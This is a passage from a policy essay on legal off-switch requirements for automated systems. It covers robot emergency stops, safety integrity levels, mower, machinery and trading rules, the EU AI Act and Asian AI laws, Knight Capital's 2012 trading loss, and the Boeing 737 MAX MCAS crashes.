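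Two-legged robots fall when they lose power. The manual for the Kangaroo, a legged robot, warns in *Emergency Halt Procedure* that the emergency stop makes the legs go limp and the robot "will collapse under its own weight". It tells users to always support the robot, for example with a crane, before pressing the button. Hardly anyone could do that in an emergency, and the advice conflicts with the principle that nobody should have to think before pressing. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid may do more harm than the hazard that prompted it.

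Manufacturers have tried gentler ways to stop a robot. Rainbow Robotics' *emergency stop procedures* describe a walking robot whose joints stiffen and stop responding to commands when someone presses the button. The robot may travel up to about a metre before stopping on flat ground, and further on slopes. Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, detects people nearby and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to the company (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier Digits had to work behind barriers and that Agility designed the new one to work without them.

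Sitting down could be the controlled part of a category 1 stop, since a seated robot is much less likely to fall when the power goes off. But the robot needs working motors, sensors and balancing software to sit. Its stop would then depend on software, an arrangement that failed on the Therac-25.

Recent research increases that dependence. According to *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), humanoids typically respond to an emergency stop with a fixed manoeuvre, whether or not it can succeed from their current position. The paper proposes software that estimates the chance of a safe stop and, if the chance is poor, damps the joints instead. This may well prevent falls, but machine learning would control the manoeuvre and help decide whether to attempt it. A simple safeguard is a timer on a separate circuit that cuts the power a few seconds after the button is pressed,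 whatever the software is doing, although the robot might still fall.

Most existing robot standards assume that a robot is fixed in place or stable when it stands still, as IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional body, observed. ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must instead actively balance, which ISO's *Robotics* says "could become unstable in the absence of power". By mid-2026 the text was a committee draft, which comes before the draft that national standards bodies vote on. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

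The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. It also leaves out robots that an operator steers continuously. ISO plans a second part on how to install balancing robots safely for particular jobs. A laboratory certifying a humanoid's emergency stop today would have no finished ISO standard for balancing robots to test it against.

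### How often may a stop fail?

No switch works every time. Engineers express the acceptable risk as a safety integrity level (SIL), a target for how often a safety function may fail when it is needed. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four levels. For a function needed no more than about once a year, each level is a range of probabilities of failure on demand.

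The effect of a band depends on how many machines are in use:

failed stops per year = number of units × demands per unit per year × probability of failure on demand

Suppose a maker has sold 10,000 robots, each needs an emergency stop once a year, and the stop fails 1 time in 100. There would be 10,000 × 1 × 0.01 = 100 failed stops a year. The table gives the same calculation for every band.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failed stops a year across 10,000 units |
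|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 to 1 |

A failure rate of 1 in 100 is at the better end of SIL 1. If each robot had to be stopped once a year, that rate would mean about one failed stop every ten years in a factory with ten robots, and about 10,000 a year across a million household robots. A law that set the same level for every product would therefore allow far more failures from popular products than from rare ones.

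Regular testing can improve the figure considerably, because a broken stop usually shows no symptoms until someone needs it. If hidden faults occur λ times per year and the stop is tested every T years, a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The probability that the stop is broken when needed is roughly λT/2. With one fault every 50 years and a yearly test, that is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2, or 1 in 100. Monthly tests would reduce it to about 1 in 1,200, which is within the SIL 3 band, although IEC 61508 also requires suitable design and development methods before a maker can claim that level.

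A second way to stop the machine also helps if it does not fail for the same reasons as the first. Two independent stops that each fail 1 time in 100 would both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each stop's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood or the loss of a shared power supply, both fail about 1 time in 1,000. Two copies of the same program offer little protection against a programming error, because both contain it.

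These calculations are also less useful for software. Switches and relays wear out at different times, so a failure rate describes them fairly well. But a programming error is present in every copy from the start, and the right conditions could trigger it in all 10,000 robots on the same day. For software, IEC 61508 therefore relies mainly on requirements for how engineers specify, write and check the code. The calculations also leave out the chance that nobody presses the button.

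### What a legal text would have to specify

A statute that merely required "an off switch" would leave the most important decisions to the manufacturer.

An off-switch requirement would have to establish who can reach the switch and what they need to use it. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets an internet-connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. The child could use a button on the oven, but not a stop command inside an app. A switch that anyone can reach can also be misused. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its escalator stop buttons for fear of pranks, and put up prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator had strangled a rider. Where stopping is risky, the law can limit who may order a shutdown. At California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified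 operator in charge of the unit may order it.

The text would also need to set a maximum stopping time or distance, measured from the press of the button until the danger has ended, not just until the software confirms the command. Perez notes that no rule can shorten the time a train needs to brake, but a rule can limit its speed or set a minimum gap between trains. Similarly, a robot that needs a metre to stop has to stay more than a metre away from people. An AI agent may sell an investor's shares before the investor has read the first confirmation, so a cap on what it can sell without approval would do more good than a faster button.

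A stop will leave different products in different states, and a statute could not list them all. It could require the maker to name the safe state for each way of using the product, and a laboratory to test the stop from the worst starting point, such as a humanoid in mid-stride with a heavy box. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) makes a similar proposal for factories, where engineers would define approved "exit states" for robots that lose their authorisation to act. The statute could also require the maker to show what keeps the product in its safe state, and for how long, if the power fails or somebody disconnects another part.

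Restarting needs its own rules. For a conveyor belt with a jammed box, a deliberate reset followed by a separate start command is enough. After a design fault, the product should stay off until someone has corrected the cause. When US regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents, they let each aircraft fly again only after its operator had modified the battery system by an approved method. For products that take commands over the internet, the law would have to specify whether the maker may restart a machine remotely after a person on site has stopped it. Under ISO's rule for machinery, no start command may take effect until someone has reset the stop button by hand.

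## Where does the law already require an off switch?

Since 1982, American law has controlled how walk-behind lawn mowers with a rotary blade stop and restart. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers* (2015) requires the user to hold a control for as long as the blade is turning, and the blade must stop within three seconds of the user letting go. Restarting it takes a further deliberate action.

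Other laws require a stop on factory machines, trading programs, some smart contracts and some AI systems. These laws differ widely in who can use the stop and whether anyone outside the company checks it.

### A mower that stops when the user lets go

If a user trips and loses hold of the handle, the mower's blade stops without anyone having to find a button in time. To check that it stops within three seconds, a tester runs the mower at full speed for at least six minutes, releases the control and times the blade.

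CPSC estimated that mower blades caused about 77,000 injuries a year, including 7,300 finger amputations. It expected the blade controls to prevent 46,500 injuries a year and save $165 million in injury costs, while adding $167 million a year to the price of mowers. The expected costs and benefits were almost equal before counting pain and suffering. CPSC made these forecasts before the rule took effect, so they don't show how many injuries the rule prevented.

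The agency worried that people would disable the control if they had to pull a starter cord after every pause. It wanted mowers to either stop the blade while the engine kept running or have a powered restart. In 1981 Congress told it to also accept simpler designs that stop the engine as well as the blade, if the starter is within 24 inches of the top of the handle or a foot shield surrounds the whole mower. Software has the same problem, because an operator who loses an hour's work whenever a program stops has a good reason to bypass the off switch.

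No outside laboratory has to approve the mower. The maker or importer tests samples from each production lot, keeps the records for three years and attaches a permanent label certifying that the mower meets the rule. A change in parts or production methods that could affect safety requires a new lot and new tests. CPSC can run its own tests, and selling a mower that fails the standard is illegal even if the maker certified it properly. For more than forty years, American law has required the off switch while letting makers and importers certify their own mowers.

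The rule defines a walk-behind mower as one that a person normally controls while walking behind it, so it does not cover robotic mowers.

### Factory machines in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive that had similar rules on stopping. It covers machinery in general and puts the duty on the manufacturer, which includes a company that builds a machine for its own use.

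The regulation's emergency-stop clauses closely follow the ISO standard, with similar exceptions. The device must be easy to see and quick to reach, and the regulation does not restrict who may press it.

Every machine also needs an ordinary stop control that brings it safely to a complete halt and takes priority over the start controls. Once the machine has stopped, the power to its moving parts must shut off. If several machines work together, the stop controls must be able to halt any connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. If a machine loses power or its network connection after someone has given a stop command, it must still stop.

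Some clauses cover machines whose software learns or changes its own behaviour. The control system must keep such a machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The machine must not learn settings that could make it dangerous. Where software performs a safety function, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data about its safety decisions and keep them for a year.

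For most machines, the manufacturer assesses the risks and declares that the product complies, although some listed categories face stricter procedures that can involve a notified body. For five years after each upload of safety software, national authorities can demand records of which versions the machine has run. Inspectors can use these records to check whether the machine still runs the version that the manufacturer assessed.

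The regulation leaves out cars, aircraft, ships and most household appliances, which come under other EU laws. It does not, for example, require a toaster to have an emergency stop. Engineers decided long ago that a plug and an ordinary switch were enough, and a law on automated control systems would have to allow similar judgements.

### Trading programs

Investment firms in the EU that trade by algorithm must have a "kill functionality". Under Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. It must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible, so that it can cancel one program's orders without cancelling the rest.

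The firm builds the function and its own staff use it. Compliance officers must at all times either have direct access to it or be able to reach someone who does. Every year the firm assesses its own trading systems, and its risk managers write a validation report for senior management to approve. A companion regulation requires trading venues, too, to be able to cancel a member's orders, for example when the member's systems have failed.

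Article 12 covers only orders that nobody has accepted yet, because a completed trade is a binding contract with someone else. Cancelling orders can also leave a firm worse off. Suppose a program has bought a block of shares and is about to sell a matching contract to protect against a fall in their price. If the firm cancels that sale, it still owns the shares but has no protection. The firm is safe when its positions are balanced, and cancelling every order may not balance them.

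Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires checks on orders before they reach the market but does not mention a kill function. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and reject those that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. The broker generally has to run these controls itself, so that a client cannot switch them off. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

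### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 because of a faulty software installation. This account follows the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm.

Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. In the last days of July, its staff installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, because a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

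The missed server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until it had filled the original. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, so Power Peg would no longer stop once an order was filled. The new software reused the marker that had once activated Power Peg, so an order with that marker would run the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

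From 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff automatic emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. It sent 97 before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alarms, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began at 9:30 a.m., marked orders started to reach the eighth server, which sent out a continuous stream of smaller orders for each one. Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and the marked orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

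Knight stopped the system about 45 minutes after the market opened. By then, the system had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 of the stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in the other 74. It still had to get rid of those positions after the system stopped. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million a few days later, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

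A kill function could have saved Knight most of the money if someone had used it early. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, so a stop at 9:35 might have limited it to around $50 million. This estimate assumes, as a rough approximation, that the loss built up evenly. Knight needed to cut the servers' connection to the market, because the servers would have kept sending new orders if it had only cancelled the unexecuted ones.

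Someone would also have had to decide to stop the system. Knight had no adequate written guidance for such an incident, and its position-monitoring tool relied on people watching a screen and did not raise an alarm. Staff who did not know what was wrong tried to repair the system before stopping it. The ISO rule for emergency stops, by contrast, is written on the assumption that people will press the button before they investigate.

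An automatic limit would probably have worked better than a button. The account that received the unwanted shares had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to the controls on outgoing orders. The firm built up about $6.65 billion in positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second. At that average rate, a working limit would have stopped the trading in about a second.

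Rule 15c3-5 already required suitable controls, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it, but regulators discovered only after the loss that Knight's controls were inadequate. EU rules now also require a limit on how many times a trading strategy can repeat itself. When a program reaches the limit, it must shut down until a designated employee turns it back on.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out an agreement automatically when certain conditions are met. Many are made hard to change or stop so that neither side can back out.

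Article 36 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires a way to stop one narrow type of autonomous software, smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. An example is a contract that releases readings from a factory's machines to a repair company once the company has paid. The vendor must include a way to end or interrupt the contract's operation, particularly to prevent it from running again by accident. If there is no vendor, the duty falls on whoever deploys the contract for others as a business. Whoever has this duty also assesses the contract and signs the declaration of conformity, and no outside test is required.

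The article does not specify who may use the stop. This is a serious omission because anyone who holds the key to a blockchain agreement's stop function, including a thief, can halt the agreement for everybody. The duty may also be short-lived. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of a package to simplify digital law. A separate bill postponed the AI rules described below.

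### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for an off switch on AI. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit decisions, education and the courts, and those that perform safety functions in certain regulated products. The people who oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act qualifies these requirements with the words "as appropriate and proportionate", so the form of the stop can vary with the system.

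Perez describes how the Act divides responsibility for stopping a system between its provider and its deployer. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must build in a way to stop it and explain this in the instructions. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, chooses the people who can stop it. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

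No public authority can directly switch off a dangerous system. A national regulator that finds one can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, and must set a deadline of no more than 15 working days. Under the Act, a recall can include disabling a system that is already in use. That deadline is reasonable for removing a product from the market, but too slow for stopping a program that is causing damage now.

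Responsibility can also move away from the company best able to stop the system. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, legally becomes its provider, even though the original developer may still run the model on its own servers. The original developer must cooperate with the new provider, but Perez notes that the Act requires this cooperation mainly for assessing conformity, not for stopping the system.

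Regulators will find it hard to check that the button works in practice. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) points out that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not just one who is present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that outsiders can see only the procedure, such as whether the company appointed and trained someone. The law on mowers avoids this problem by setting a time limit that anyone with a stopwatch can test.

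The Act does not define a safe state either. If an employer stops a program halfway through sorting 1,000 job applications, the program will do no further harm, but 500 applicants may already have scores that nobody trusts. A sensible procedure would set those scores aside and pass all the applications to a person, but Article 14 does not specify this.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit. According to Bauer, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in the products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation 2026/1744.

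Article 14 and the proposal for automated control systems also overlap only partly in the software they cover. A credit-scoring program that gives a bank employee a number may count as high-risk, but the proposal leaves out software that only advises. An AI agent that books travel or edits a company's files acts by itself, but it is not high-risk unless its purpose falls within one of the listed areas.

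### Emergency shutdown in Korea and Vietnam

Since 2020, South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has let the head of any central government agency ask a company or user to shut down an intelligent system to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company or user must comply unless they have good cause not to.

The Korean law does much less to ensure that a shutdown will be possible. The science minister may publish minimum safety measures that include an emergency shutdown, but can only recommend that companies adopt them. A company could therefore receive a lawful shutdown request and have no quick way to carry it out. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement the shutdown function. Perez doubts that the power to request a shutdown would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the central government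 and no dedicated organisation is responsible for it.

Of the laws in Perez's survey, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. A state agency can also order a suspension or recall without waiting for the company to fail to act. Organisations and people using the system must record the incident, report it and help with the response, but the law does not expressly require them to stop the system, although they may be closest to it.

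These duties begin only after a serious incident. For a system already in use when the law took effect, the authorities can act before any incident and have it suspended if they decide that it risks causing serious harm. This power lasts for a transition period of 12 months, or 18 in health care, education and finance.

### What Montana enacted

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards, such as the framework published by NIST. Operators may include a shutdown procedure in the policy but do not have to. Commentators sometimes cite the Act as an American shutdown law, but legislators removed the shutdown duty before passing the bill. As introduced, the bill would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable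 time.

Perez found no American law written for AI that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. California and New York require the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, but not to stop the model involved. In September 2026, California's governor asked experts to consider an AI shutoff but did not yet require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

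### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez examined forty legal and voluntary instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to make stopping possible. Only three of these requirements apply to a running system: those in the EU AI Act, Korea's older framework act and Vietnam's law. The other four apply to a service or to someone's use of it.

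| Instrument | Who stops it | What triggers the stop | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The assigned overseer or the deployer; regulators can order a withdrawal or recall | The overseer's judgement, or reason to suspect a risk | The running system, its use or its sale |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The company or user, at a government agency's request | Imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
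| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | The developer and provider, or a state agency by order | A serious incident | The running system or its sale |
| Korea, AI framework act | The company, on the science minister's order | An official finding that it broke the act | The company's supply of the system |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | The provider, or a regulator by order | Illegal content, or a serious or uncorrected breach | The content or the service |
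| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider, or a regulator by order | A major security threat, or a serious or uncorrected breach | The service |
| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider, by revoking a licence within 96 hours | A licensee's change that prevents the system from labelling its output as AI-made | The licensee's use |

Perez counted a provision if it let a public authority order a halt, obliged a private party to carry one out, or required the system to have a built-in way to halt. An order to end a legal violation counted if obeying it might mean withdrawing the service, which is how Korea's newer act qualified. Perez did not count recommendations, duties to report incidents, or measures against a single user.

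China's 2026 measures on AI services that imitate human company require the provider to end the service promptly when a user asks to leave. This is the provision most like the switch on a toaster, but Perez did not count it because it stops the system only for that user.

The figure of seven in forty depends heavily on how the instruments are counted. Perez's table has 28 rows, one of which covers thirteen similar American statutes on companion chatbots. None of those statutes requires a stop, and counting them as one instrument would raise the share from 17.5% to 25%. Another twelve of the forty are international agreements, technical standards or voluntary company commitments, most of which have no legal force on any subject. If the list counted the chatbot statutes as one and omitted both these twelve and the two American federal documents, an executive order and a voluntary accord, half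 of the remaining fourteen entries would contain a binding stop. Under any of these counts, only three instruments reach a running system.

Perez also left out laws that regulate older activities that now use AI. The survey therefore omits the rules on mowers, machinery and trading, as well as a Texas law that requires the state to suspend or restrict an automated vehicle that is not safe to operate. Looking only at AI laws makes compulsory off switches seem rarer than they are. Legislators have written the most precise off-switch requirements for machines they already understood and whose dangers they knew.

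Perez's separate study of AI incidents helps show which kind of duty would be useful. Two language models classified reports of 1,213 incidents, and Perez settled some of their disagreements. Nobody stopped the system in 972 cases. In 632 of those, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 lacked the legal authority to require one and the other 126 lacked the technology. A coding rule raised the legal share by automatically counting harm from deepfakes and similar content as a gap in the law.

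The pattern reversed for systems that acted by themselves over several steps, mostly vehicles, robots and software agents. In 30 of 35 such cases, the missing element was technical. The sample is small, and Perez considers the classification by autonomy the least reliable part of the data. But these are the systems the proposal covers, and a power to order a stop would often have achieved nothing because the maker had not built a way to stop them in time.

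## What did the Boeing 737 MAX show about override and certification?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The cockpit had switches that could disable the flight software later involved in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The aircraft therefore had both an off switch and a certificate from a body outside the company, so its history can be used to test both parts of the proposal.

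### Software that moved the tail

The MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that dates from the 1960s. Boeing's tests showed that the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wings stall and lose lift. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s.

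MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to bring the aircraft's nose down. Pilots normally adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser with an electric motor so that the aircraft flies steadily without constant force on the control column. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS took over this motor when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were fully retracted and the angle of attack was above a threshold.

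Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and let it tilt the stabiliser by up to about 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 it extended the software to low speeds, where the tail has less effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of American and foreign regulators, describes this as a change from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

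The limit applied to each activation, so repeated activations could add up. MCAS could also tilt the stabiliser further than the pilots could with their switches. On the cockpit scale, where one unit is one degree and 4 is neutral, the switches could not move the stabiliser below 3.85 with the flaps up. In the second crash, MCAS moved it to 2.1 in its first nine seconds.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor stuck on a high reading, MCAS would start when there was no danger of a stall. The pilots could stop it with their trim switches, but it would start again five seconds after they released them, because the reading was still high.

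### The pilots' three controls

The trim switches, on each pilot's control wheel, were a human override. They could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement but left MCAS running.

The off switch was a pair of cutout switches on the console between the pilots, which disconnected the trim motor from both MCAS and the pilots' trim switches. On the previous 737, one of the two switches cut off only the automatic commands, so the pilots could keep their own electric trim. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had changed the switches on the MAX so that either one cut off both the automatic commands and the pilots' electric trim.

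With the motor disconnected, the pilots had to move the stabiliser by turning a hand wheel linked to it by cables. Moving the stabiliser one degree took about 15 turns of the wheel.

### The Lion Air flights

Lion Air crews had the same fault on two successive flights of one aircraft. On the first, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column shook throughout the flight to warn of a stall, and the speed and altitude displays on the two sides showed different values. The crew countered several nose-down movements with the trim switches before the captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches. When the captain turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so the captain turned it off again and the crew trimmed by hand until landing.

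The captain reported some of the warnings to an engineer, but the aircraft took off again with the faulty sensor. It crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 as flight 610 from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The flight recorder shows that the new crew also countered MCAS with the trim switches. They had the flaps extended for almost two minutes, which prevented MCAS from working. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not use the cutout switches, and their last few corrections were too small.

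The crew had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. Indonesia's investigators listed this omission among nine contributing factors, along with a repair shop's miscalibration of the sensor. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that they found Boeing set off the chain of events, but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors.

Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. If a faulty sensor caused repeated nose-down trim, pilots were to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. In December 2018 the FAA's analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, so for more than four months safety depended on pilots using the off switch correctly.

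### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. The sequence of events below comes from the Ethiopian government's final report, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5:38:44 | The left sensor's reading begins to go wrong and soon reaches 74.5 degrees, against about 15 on the right | 5.6 |
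| 5:40:00 | MCAS pushes the nose down for nine seconds | 2.1 |
| 5:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for two seconds | 2.3 |
| 5:40:22 | MCAS activates again, and the captain counters it | 2.3 |
| 5:40:38 | The crew uses the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 5:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command, but the stabiliser does not move | 2.3 |
| 5:41:56 | The first officer, after trying to trim by hand, says "It is not working" | 2.3 |
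| 5:43:11 | With the motor reconnected, the crew makes two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 5:43:21 | MCAS activates for about five seconds | 1.0 |
| 5:43:44 | The recordings end as the aircraft dives | |

The cutout switches worked as designed, since the third MCAS command had no effect. But they left the stabiliser where MCAS and the captain's corrections had put it, far too nose-down for level flight. While the motor was off, the crew had to pull on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds to keep the nose up.

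The hand wheel should have let the pilots correct the stabiliser. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *ET 302 AIB Interim Investigation Report* (2020) describes how investigators tested this in a training simulator, using the accident aircraft's weight and balance. With the stabiliser at 2.5 units, pilots could barely move the wheel at 220 knots. At 250 and 300 knots they could not move it, even together. The accident aircraft was flying at about 340 knots.

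A Boeing test rig gave a less extreme result. At 340 knots and 1.5 degrees out of trim, participants could turn the wheel with two hands but not with one. The rig could not reproduce the actual error of 2.5 degrees. For that, Boeing calculated a force of 42 to 53 pounds, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*, and the crew would have needed about 40 turns. The first officer could not correct the trim with the wheel, whether it was stuck or just extremely stiff.

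Pulling on the column made the wheel harder for the pilots to turn. The column moves the elevator, a hinged section at the back of the stabiliser, and air pressing on the raised elevator also loads the stabiliser. Training material from the early 1980s taught a technique called the "roller coaster" to get round this, according to The Air Current's *Vestigal design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations*. The pilots briefly stop pulling, let the nose drop, turn the wheel while the load is lighter, and then pull up again. Later manuals mentioned the problem but did not describe the manoeuvre in detail. The manoeuvre also loses height, and flight 302 was only 1,500 feet above the airfield when the crew disconnected the motor.

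The crew's actions also made the wheel harder to turn. French investigators faulted the captain for trimming too little and for not reducing thrust as the speed rose, according to AIN (2023), an aviation news service. In its instructions after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had noted that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the forces before cutting out the motor. If the captain had held the trim switch longer before the motor was cut out, the aircraft would probably have remained controllable.

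Using the off switch sooner might not have been enough. When the first MCAS activation ended, the stabiliser was at 2.1 units and the aircraft was flying at roughly 265 knots. The simulator pilots could not turn the trim wheel in similar conditions, so a crew that cut out the motor then, without trimming first, might not have been able to turn it either. The off switch was reliable only after another control had reversed MCAS's trim, so it did not meet ISO's expectations for an emergency stop.

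### The assumption that pilots would react at once

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, immediately relieve the force on the column and follow their memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". These classes determine how much protection a design needs, so the assumption about pilots helped justify relying on one sensor.

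The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that the guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches 38 seconds after MCAS first activated.

Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the tests left out much of what made the real failure confusing. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have but did not simulate the faulty sensor that triggered it, so the test pilots had no shaking control column and no conflicting speed and altitude readings. Boeing also expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS stopped whenever pilots trimmed and then started again.

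The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond with what happened on the two accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight. The three crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely tried the cutout switches only after several MCAS activations. This pattern matters more to the certification question than the pilots' individual mistakes, because the safety case for MCAS depended on nearly every crew responding correctly.

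### Certification by Boeing's own employees

Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets selected employees of an aircraft manufacturer decide on the agency's behalf whether parts of a new airliner's design comply with the rules. The manufacturer pays these employees, and the FAA supervises their work. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

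The international panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it (Polek, 2019, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*). Boeing's technical description lacked full details of when MCAS activated and how far it could push the nose down (AviationPros, *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*). The panel also found that the documents did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function" (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*).

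Boeing's staff also misled the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had concealed from these officials that MCAS now worked at low speeds. The officials then left MCAS out of their training requirements. Only one of the two pilots stood trial, and a jury acquitted him.

Incomplete disclosure explains only part of what happened. American and European regulators knew by 2016 that the trim switches might not work in some unusual conditions and that pilots would then need the hand wheel, according to a Reuters story carried by SABC News. Europe's regulator accepted this partly because training would "clearly explain" those situations, but the flight manual that Reuters examined did not list them.

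The rules for modified aircraft also narrowed the review. Boeing applied for a change to the existing 737 certificate, so it had to reassess only the parts it changed and those the changes affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure, but that the procedure did not adequately cover how several changes combined or how pilots would cope with them.

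Reviewers disagreed about how far to blame delegation. The international panel said that, with adequate FAA involvement, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" (quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*). The House committee's report, written by its majority staff, blamed the FAA's oversight as well as Boeing's design. The panel's view fits the missing information better, since an independent laboratory given the same incomplete description could have made the same mistake. But an examiner who did not work for Boeing would have had less reason to accept a convenient hazard class or to keep quiet about a worrying simulator result.

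### What fixed the aircraft

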